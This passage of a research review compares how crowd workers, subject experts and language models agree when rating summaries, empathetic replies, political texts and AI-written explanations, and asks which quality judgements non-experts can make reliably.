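Such a difference can be large. Haldar and colleagues report an alpha of -0.39 between workers and experts on fluency in *SummEval*, although the correlation was close to zero. This combination arises when one panel's ratings are systematically higher than the other's, because alpha penalises a difference in level and correlation ignores it. If both panels had answered yes or no using the same threshold on the scale, their approval rates could have been far apart.

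Kumar and colleagues split their own ratings into yes and no at every possible cut-off. They measured agreement with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of a judge's yes answers that are right with the share of true yeses that the judge finds. On whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, F1 between the crowd and one of the experts ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on the cut-off on the seven-point scale. For each of the nine questions in that framework, at least one cut-off gave an F1 of 100 for some pair of judges.

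The high scores are misleading because F1 can be high simply because both groups say yes to nearly everything. Suppose experts approve 95 of 100 texts and workers approve 95 at random, without reading them. Both groups will approve about 90 of the same texts, which gives an F1 of 95 but a kappa of 0. A study that reports a high match on converted ratings should therefore also report the cut-off and the share of yes answers.

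We also can't tell from converted ratings how people would have answered a yes-or-no question, because each person would have set their own threshold. Studies that offered two options from the start provide stronger evidence. Snow and colleagues did this in two of their early tasks and got good results, but those tasks were easy. A much newer study used harder material and included language models in the comparison.

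### Language models as a third panel

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text classification tasks from 14 political science papers. Each task had one two-option question, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, or whether it contains moral rhetoric. Three human coders, 13 language models and crowd workers followed the same written instructions, known as a codebook. The human coders were the researchers themselves, doctoral students trained in political science. They were not specialists in all 14 subjects, but they compared their answers on some of the tasks with those of the original coders or subject experts and found no systematic sign of extra disagreement.

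The coders and the models judged 100 texts per task. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model but the oldest had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. On the other seven tasks, alpha fell to 0.28 among the coders and to between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models. These models therefore agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other, and both kinds of agreement were lower on the same tasks.

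The 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did on both groups of tasks. Each worker judged only 20 texts for one task. Half were the texts on which the models agreed most, and half were those on which they agreed least. This mixture is harder than a random sample, so the crowd's figures are probably lower than in an ordinary study. The codebooks may also have suited the models, because the researchers wrote them with help from GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from 2026, and followed a template based on advice for instructing language models. Paid workers may be less willing to read such instructions closely.

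All three panels tended to disagree about the same texts. On the seven more reliable tasks, the models matched a given coder on 89% of texts where the other two coders agreed, but on only 66% where the other two disagreed. Crowd workers also disagreed more on texts that the coders had disagreed about. When a worker and an expert disagree, the text or the question may be ambiguous, and the expert's answer may be no more correct than the worker's.

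Rewriting the question had a large effect on agreement. In one task, coders judged whether a text discussed an adversary's domestic politics, and their alpha was about 0.27. After the researchers added clearer definitions, rules for inclusion and exclusion, and guidance for mixed cases, alpha among the coders rose to 0.64, and several models' agreement with the coders reached between 0.54 and 0.64. Two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions. Some of the coders' improvement could come from seeing the same texts a second time, but that can't explain the improvement in the models, which had no memory of the first attempt. Before replacing one panel with another, researchers could first check whether the question itself is causing the disagreement.

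Models also did well in the empathy study. The median kappa between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, was 0.60, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts. The comparison slightly favours the model, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of three experts' ratings, which varies less than one expert's ratings. The model tended to agree less with the experts on questions where they disagreed with each other. The crowd's agreement with experts followed that pattern only weakly.

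### Which panel should a model match?

A model's measured accuracy depends heavily on whose answers count as correct. Narayanan had Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters rate all the summaries in *SummEval*. Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowd's. Smaller versions of the model agreed less with the experts, and the correlation fell to 0.13 for the smallest, which is one sixty-fourth the size. Every version agreed about equally poorly with the crowd, so a developer who had only the crowd's ratings would have seen no benefit from using the larger model.

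Newer models don't automatically agree with experts on every criterion. Haldar and colleagues compared Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, two more recent open models, with the same experts:

| Criterion | Alpha, Gemma 3 and experts | Alpha, Qwen 3.5 and experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherence | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Consistency | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Relevance | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Fluency | -0.42 | -0.11 |

The poor result on fluency may come partly from the wording. The models were instructed to look for formatting problems, and all the summaries in the dataset were in lower case. A model that counted missing capitals as a problem would give lower ratings than an expert who ignored them. The researchers also trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' ratings from the language models' internal activity, and these reached an alpha of nearly 0.6 on fluency. The internal activity apparently reflected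 much of what the experts cared about, even though the language models' scores did not.

A model can also match a crowd's average judgement more closely than a typical member of the crowd does. In *HumanAgencyBench*, workers and models scored assistant responses by deducting points for specific faults. OpenAI's o3 had an alpha of 0.58 with the workers' average score, while a typical worker had an alpha of 0.32 with the average of the others. Averaging smooths out individual workers' random mistakes, and the model makes fewer such mistakes than they do. These results show that the model is consistent and roughly agrees with the crowd, but they don't show that either is right.

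Models agree with one another even more closely. Alpha between pairs of the four models in that study ranged from 0.72 to 0.80, though it varied with what they were judging. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 reached 0.93 on whether an assistant left important decisions to the user, but only 0.63 on whether it encouraged learning. As with workers, this agreement could reflect shared misconceptions, especially if the models were trained on similar text.

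Brassard and colleagues carried out the most relevant test for explanations, using 2024 models and the ACORN ratings, in which four of the eight criteria were plain yes-or-no questions. The researchers first replaced one of the five workers with a model, which hardly changed the group's agreement. With GPT-4o, alpha rose from 0.40 to 0.44 on whether an explanation is factual and fell from 0.43 to 0.42 on whether it contains unnecessary information.

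GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation with the workers' majority labels of 0.90 on whether an explanation contrasts the possible answers, 0.69 on whether it is factual, 0.61 on whether it is well written, and only 0.46 on whether it contains unnecessary information. A model could therefore work well as one of five annotators and still be a poor substitute for all five.

They also tested whether a model could help when few workers are available. The majority labels of two randomly chosen workers had a correlation of about 0.81 with the labels of all five. Adding a model raised this to 0.83, while adding a third worker raised it to 0.89. With three or four workers, adding a model barely changed the correlation or slightly lowered it.

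This last comparison favours the human rater because each worker's own answer counts towards the majority label, while the model's doesn't. A fairer test would compare both additions with the verdicts of people outside the group.

The larger problem is that Brassard and colleagues, as they acknowledge, treated the majority judgement as the truth. Suppose three of five workers accept the false claim that blue light has a longer wavelength, and a model rejects it. The model is right, but this method counts its answer as an error. A model's score can therefore fall as it gets better at finding mistakes that laypeople miss.

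The newer studies weaken ACORN's conclusion that models can't replace human raters. By 2026, models agreed with attentive coders about as closely as the coders agreed with each other, on two-option questions about nontrivial material. The models also agreed with those coders more closely than paid workers did. But the coders were classifying political texts, which rarely requires checking whether a scientific claim is true. Repeating ACORN's test with current models, and with subject experts as the standard, would give much better evidence about explanations.

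### When the expert is the wrong standard

All of these comparisons assume there is an expert opinion for the crowd or the model to match. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) question this in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. They studied nine experts, three from language technology research and six from the IT industry, who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity, innovativeness and market size. They used a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to predict each expert's exact scores. Without examples, it was right 34% of the time for one expert and 2% for another.

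The researchers also adjusted the model with information about each expert. When they added the expert's own description of the scoring criteria to basic background information, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts. They suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that a single stable standard may not exist for subjective qualities. The evidence is indirect, because a small model may be bad at using such descriptions, and the experts wrote them after scoring. Market size is also a matter of forecasting and opinion, unlike the wavelength of blue light, so the argument is stronger for a question about overall quality than for one about factual accuracy.

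Other experts disagreed on apparently simple matters too. In one of the four frameworks in the empathy study, experts judged whether replies were easy to understand and used language that seemed accurate. Weighted kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.41 on this question, and the crowd's kappa with the experts' median rating was 0.35. Workers can't reasonably be expected to match experts more closely than the experts match each other, so Kumar and colleagues recommend measuring agreement among experts first and using it as the benchmark for everyone else.

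Even experts who agree perfectly with one another may be poor at predicting how ordinary readers will respond. The empathy study tested this directly, because in one of its collections the people who had asked for support also rated the replies they received. On six of the nine questions in that framework, the crowd's ratings were closer than the experts' to the recipients' own, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. An expert may correctly identify a reply as dismissive by the standards of communication research even though the person who received it felt accepted.

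Kumar and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. Recipients and workers may both have given high ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings look alike even if they disagreed about which replies were better. Stricter experts would have low kappa with the recipients even if they ranked the replies in the same order, because kappa counts a difference in level as disagreement. Asking recipients to choose between two replies to the same message, and then asking workers and experts to predict the choice, would measure how well they understand recipients' preferences separately from how generously they rate.

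## Which of the four questions can non-experts answer about an explanation?

Non-experts can tell whether an explanation is readable. They can often check whether it is true if they have time and a source, but a confident explanation of a wrong answer misleads most of them. There is much less evidence that they notice omissions, and their overall judgments depend partly on style.

To find out which questions non-experts can answer, researchers would have to ask lay workers and subject experts the same four yes-or-no questions about the same explanations. None of the closest studies did exactly this. Some used rating scales or asked about claims instead of explanations, and several had experts but no laypeople.

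### Is it fluent?

*Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways for a program to explain its predictions about loans and diabetes risk, either by filling in fixed templates or by having a GPT model write the reply. Nine AI experts and 11 laypeople rated replies from 20 conversations on a scale of 1 to 5. On coherence, meaning whether a reply flows logically and fits the conversation, the experts gave the templates 3.50 on average and the model 4.57. The laypeople scored both lower, at 2.96 and 4.33, but preferred the model's replies by a similar margin.

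*Supporting Answerers with Feedback in Social Q&A* (Frens, Walker and Hsieh, 2018) studied homework answers on Brainly, a website where students help one another. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated how understandable each answer was, including its grammar and clarity. For a sample of 50 answers, the workers' ratings averaged 4.02 out of 5, and those of the researchers, who acted as the experts, averaged 4.16. Neither group was much more lenient overall, but they may still have disagreed about individual answers.

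People wrote those homework answers, and models now write more smoothly than many people do. In ACORN, the majority of workers rated 97% of GPT-3.5's explanations for one set of questions as well-written, and nearly all of those for the other. When ratings are this high, a yes-or-no question can still identify corrupted text, but it can't show which of two good models writes better.

Replacing the workers with experts may not improve agreement. In *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility* (Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues, 2022), three of the researchers answered yes-or-no questions about explanations, including whether each was a well-formed sentence. They said yes 83% of the time for the human-written explanations in e-SNLI, but their agreement (alpha) was only 0.04. For those in ECQA, they said yes 60% of the time, and alpha was still only 0.22.

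A bigger concern is that good style may raise the scores for other qualities. This may have happened when GPT-3.5 polished the CoS-E explanations and their average factuality score rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Brassard and colleagues collected ratings of 500 originals but only 250 polished versions. If these are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.02 to 0.30, so the true effect could be tiny.

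If 8% of the explanations had moved from "N/A" (-1) to "true" (1) and nothing else had changed, the average would have risen by the same 0.16. A better test would compare the 250 polished explanations with their originals and have experts rate both versions. If workers' scores rose but experts' scores did not, style would be the likely cause.

### Is it factually accurate?

The most encouraging evidence comes from crowd fact-checking, in which workers judge public statements that professionals have already checked. In *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021) had ten Mechanical Turk workers judge each of 60 statements about COVID-19 from PolitiFact, a US fact-checking website. The workers used PolitiFact's six labels, which range from "true" to "pants-on-fire", and had to cite a web page and write a reason.

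The workers' average ratings rose with the professionals' labels. When the researchers grouped the six labels into a truer half and a falser half, the crowd's averages differed clearly between the two. *In Crowd Veritas*, a thesis combining several such studies, also concludes that non-experts' judgments of truthfulness often align with experts'.

Individual workers' answers were weaker than these averages. Workers chose exactly the professionals' label only 13% to 21% of the time, depending on their political views, compared with 17% for random guessing. This measure is harsh because it counts a near miss as an error, but it shows how much the result depends on averaging ten people's answers.

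When the researchers reduced each worker's answers from six levels to two before averaging them, the crowd no longer clearly separated the truer statements from the falser ones. The researchers had chosen the cut-off that best preserved agreement among workers, and another might have matched the professionals better. Workers might also answer differently if asked a yes-or-no question directly. Still, success on a six-level scale may not carry over to yes-or-no questions.

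Workers in these studies could also find professional verdicts online, which won't exist for an explanation that a model has just written. Roitero and colleagues removed PolitiFact from the search results, but two other fact-checking sites, Snopes and FactCheck.org, made up about 19% of the sources workers cited. They also mention an earlier study without such a filter, in which around 73% of workers used PolitiFact.

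The fact-checking workers also spent three to five minutes on each statement, whereas the workers of Wiegreffe and colleagues needed less than eight seconds to accept or reject each explanation. At $15 an hour, three minutes of work cost 75 cents, compared with the 4 cents that Wiegreffe and colleagues paid per verdict. The results of crowd fact-checking are therefore weak evidence of how well workers judge explanations quickly after a single reading.

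When workers get it wrong, they seem to be too generous. *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness* (Soprano, Roitero and colleagues, 2021) reports workers' ratings of 180 statements by US and Australian politicians, with equal numbers at each level of the professionals' scales. The ratings still leaned towards agreement, so workers must have accepted some false statements. The researchers suspect that the scale, which ran from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", may have contributed. They also cite a study of 20 documents about vaccination in which experts gave lower ratings than crowd workers.

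### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

A generated explanation makes an argument, unlike most politicians' statements. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested how such arguments affect people's judgments. They asked Prolific workers whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. Some workers saw only the claim, some also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and some saw the claim with an explanation by ChatGPT that argued for a verdict. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

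| What workers saw | Correct on all claims | Correct where ChatGPT was right | Correct where ChatGPT was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the claim | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

Explanations and passages helped about equally overall, and the explanations took less than half as long to read. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers who read its explanation did worse than those who saw only the claim. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, or that they knew nothing about the topic and trusted ChatGPT.

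These figures also give rough estimates of sensitivity and specificity. A worker who reached the same verdict as the explanation had in effect accepted it, so workers accepted 87% of the explanations with a correct verdict and rejected 35% of those with a wrong one. With only 16 workers in each condition, the 35% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

Workers with these error rates will hardly distinguish a good model from a poor one. If 90% of one model's explanations are correct and 60% of another's, workers will approve about 85% and 78%. The approval rate for a single model can still look reassuring, since workers will approve about 82% of its explanations if 78% are correct. A majority vote of three independent workers would reject even fewer wrong explanations, only 28% of them.

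Si and colleagues chose difficult claims, so ordinary mistakes may be easier to notice. They also asked about the claim rather than the explanation, and an explanation can reach the right verdict through false reasoning. On the other hand, they used a 2023 ChatGPT model. Current models make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may well be harder to spot.

Workers were less likely to follow a wrong explanation when they also saw the passages, or when they saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. Neither approach made them more accurate overall than the passages alone. Researchers who want workers to judge truth should therefore give them a source to check rather than expect the explanation to provide its own evidence.

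Length can mislead people too. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people from Prolific read models' explanations of their answers to exam and trivia questions and estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

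The overestimate is partly understandable, because the researchers selected questions from across the range of the models' confidence. As a result, only 50% to 63% of the answers were right, and people may reasonably expect better from an AI system. That doesn't explain the effect of length. Workers may trust one model more than another just because it writes longer explanations.

People also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the explanations were worded to express doubt where the model's internal confidence was low. Workers don't get this clue if the model always sounds certain.

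### Laypeople and experts on the same facts

Feustel and colleagues provide the most direct comparison, because both of their groups rated the factual correctness of the same explanations. They told everyone to rely only on the data provided and to treat any added information as incorrect, however plausible it was. These are the average ratings for each type of explanation:

| Type of explanation | Experts, template | Experts, model | Laypeople, template | Laypeople, model |
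| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much each input influenced the prediction | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |
| Which changes would alter the prediction | 4.49 | 3.68 | 3.17 | 3.77 |
| Similar cases | 4.60 | 4.20 | 3.17 | 3.80 |
| Background knowledge | 4.52 | 4.60 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| All types | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |

The model did worst on the first type, which described a bar chart. It sometimes confused bars that counted for a prediction with bars that counted against it. The experts rated these explanations more than two points below the templates, while the laypeople rated them only 0.6 points below, a difference that could be due to chance.

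The paper's abstract states that laypeople considered the model more accurate than the templates, but the overall difference of 0.2 could easily be due to chance too (p = 0.42). A clearer finding is that laypeople rated the templates almost a full point lower than the experts did. The templates were accurate but sometimes technical and awkward, and laypeople may have mistaken poor style for poor accuracy. If so, non-experts not only accept mistakes in fluent explanations but also reject accurate explanations that are awkwardly written.

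The evidence is weak, though. The laypeople came from the researchers' own networks, and some participants couldn't see the charts because of a technical fault. Agreement on factual correctness was also close to zero in both groups, with an alpha of 0.02 for the experts and 0.04 for the laypeople. These figures cover only the three people in each group who agreed most.

Kunz and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with yes-or-no questions. Alpha among the three researchers was -0.03 on whether ECQA's human-written explanations were factually correct. They said yes 59% of the time, so lopsided answers didn't cause the low alpha. Many of the explanations argued against answer options that were unlikely rather than impossible, and people can reasonably disagree about whether such arguments are factually correct. Alpha was 0.73 for one model's e-SNLI explanations, which mostly recombined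 parts of two given sentences. As in the empathy study, the benchmark for workers should be how well the experts agree with one another on that kind of explanation.

### Does it leave out anything important?

The homework study comes closest to comparing laypeople and experts on omissions. One of its criteria was whether a student could use the answer to solve similar problems. To score well, an answer had to explain a strategy, give an example or link to a source, so a bare "x = 4" would score badly.

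| Criterion | Experts | Crowd workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, relevant and complete | 4.25 | 4.17 |
| Understandable | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| Helps with similar problems | 2.88 | 3.39 |

Workers were slightly stricter than the experts on the first two criteria but half a point more generous on the third, perhaps because they tended to overlook a missing method. But the experts were the researchers who devised the criteria, partly to encourage fuller explanations, so they may have been unusually strict about missing methods.

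Soprano and colleagues asked workers whether statements were complete or told "only a part of the story". The researchers couldn't check the answers because the professional fact-checkers had labeled only overall truthfulness. The workers' average completeness ratings correlated with their truthfulness ratings, with rank correlations of 0.53 for the US statements and 0.42 for the Australian ones. Some correlation is natural because half-truths are less truthful, but workers may also have relied on a general impression. They spent about 85 seconds on overall truthfulness, including finding a source, and less than ten seconds on completeness.

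Experts can supply a standard for judging explanations, but a single reference explanation isn't enough. Jansen, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On the Challenges of Evaluating Compositional Explanations in Multi-Hop Inference*, examined explanations for science exam questions that combine two or more facts. Science teachers provided 126,000 ratings of whether facts were relevant, and identified 80,000 relevant facts missing from the reference explanations. Scoring models against these references had substantially underestimated how complete the models' explanations were, because the models often reached the answer by a different valid route.

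None of Frens, Soprano, Jansen or their colleagues asked both laypeople and experts the same yes-or-no question about missing content. The most plausible reading of the evidence is that workers will probably miss omissions if they have no list of required points, and may report omissions that don't matter if they have a list copied from one reference.

If experts write a list that allows for different valid explanations, workers only have to find each point in the text. In the study by Qin and colleagues, a crowd majority matched the experts on 84% of comparable checks. Those checks concerned whether a response followed instructions, so agreement could be lower for explanations, particularly when a point appears in unfamiliar words. A worker can easily see whether an explanation of why the sky is blue mentions violet, but may not recognise that "the eye's response falls off at the shortest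 visible wavelengths" covers the same point.

### Is it correct overall?

Laypeople may not prefer the more accurate reply. Feustel and colleagues also asked which of the two replies people preferred, and most experts and laypeople chose the model's. Laypeople did so even for the descriptions of bar charts, where the experts had found the most errors. Participants mentioned the model's fluency, tone and clarity, and some found a well-written but partly flawed reply more helpful than a correct but dry one.

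ACORN shows a similar pattern. GPT-3.5's explanations for the commonsense questions averaged 3.20 stars, slightly more than the 3.05 for ECQA's human-written ones. Yet workers found that ECQA's explanations added more new information, and 96% of them made the difference between the answers clear, compared with 1% of GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5's main advantage was its writing, since workers called 97% of its explanations well-written but only 57% of ECQA's. ECQA's explanations also contained more unnecessary information and scored slightly lower on factuality, so style may not be the only reason they got fewer stars.

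Frens and colleagues report a more favourable result, a correlation of 0.62 between the workers' ratings and their own. With only 50 answers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to nearly 0.8. They give a single correlation for three criteria, and part of it may reflect both groups giving the lowest scores to the same criterion. The ratings were also in stars, so the correlation doesn't show how often the two groups would have given the same verdict of right or wrong.

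*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no questions that lead to an overall verdict of good or bad. An evaluator first checks whether an explanation contains the necessary parts, such as a stated choice and a reason, and a single missing part makes the explanation bad. The evaluator then checks qualities such as grammar, coherence and conciseness. Two experts applied these rules to 920 explanations by people and models. Their agreement was about 0.87 on the researchers' own measure, which penalises disagreements more the further apart the two judgements are.

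The researchers wanted a form simple enough for anyone to use, but no laypeople tested it. An explanation rated good may also be incorrect, because evaluators judge whether its evidence is plausible, not whether it is true. A sound explanation counts as bad if it repeats itself. In the essay-grading task, the models chose the right grade only 48% of the time. Evaluators called few explanations bad in any task, so many of the "good" ones for essays must have supported a wrong grade.

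The choice of experts matters too. For *Is Explanation All You Need?* (Di Bonaventura, Siciliani and colleagues, 2024), 15 AI researchers read explanations of why a text was or wasn't abusive. They didn't consider 39% of the reference explanations good, although the study judged models against those references. On average, they rated their own expertise in abusive language research at 2.47 out of 5. They were experts in AI but not necessarily in abusive language, so a crowd that disagreed with them could still be right.

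### Highly rated but no more useful

An explanation might not help anyone even if laypeople and experts give it the same high rating. Kunz and colleagues compared explanations from two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, one trained only to write explanations and the other trained to classify answers as well. They gave the explanations to BERT, a small language model that had to choose among five answers to each commonsense question.

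| | Explanation-only version | Version that also classified answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explanations that support the label | 51% | 32% |
| Factually correct explanations | 44% | 33% |
| Explanations with valid reasoning | 29% | 11% |
| BERT's accuracy with the explanations | 46.0% | 46.8% |

The researchers rated the first version's explanations much higher, but BERT did equally well with either version when trained on explanations of the same kind. It got 34% right without any explanations. The second version added new information more often, and most of its explanations that did so were false. The researchers suggest that even false additions may have given BERT useful hints. The result shows only that higher-rated explanations aren't always more useful, not that people should ignore accuracy, since a person might find the same additions confusing or misleading.

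Evidence about human readers supports the same conclusion. Si and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Joshi and colleagues in which explanations did little to help people answer questions, especially when the explanations were misleading. People can also overestimate how useful explanations are before they have seen any. Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked participants how useful a system that explains its decisions would be, both before and after they read explanations from four fairly small models. The ratings fell by 48%.

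Researchers can measure usefulness directly by giving people a task with and without the explanation. The experiment by Si and colleagues is a good example to follow because it reports results separately for right and wrong explanations. An average over both would have hidden the harm the wrong ones did.

### Evidence for each question

| Question | What a worker needs to see | Likely direction of error | Strength of the evidence |
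| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is it fluent? | The explanation alone | Little error on badly broken text. With fluent models, nearly every answer is yes. | Moderate for spotting bad text, weak for comparing fluent models. Feustel and Frens compared laypeople with experts, but on rating scales. |
| Is it factually accurate? | The explanation and a reliable source, with paid time to check it | Too many yeses for convincing mistakes, and possibly too many noes for clumsy truths | The strongest of the four, but mostly about claims. Si used true-or-false answers, while Feustel compared laypeople with experts on a five-point scale. |
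| Does it leave out anything important? | The question, the intended reader and a list of required points | Without a list, probably too few reported omissions. With a list from one reference, too many. | Weak. The closest comparison is a rating of homework answers. |
| Is it correct overall? | Everything needed for the other three questions | Probably too many yeses for well-written explanations | Weak. Frens found a moderate correlation on 50 answers, and only experts and models tested the yes-or-no form in *Rubrik's Cube*. |
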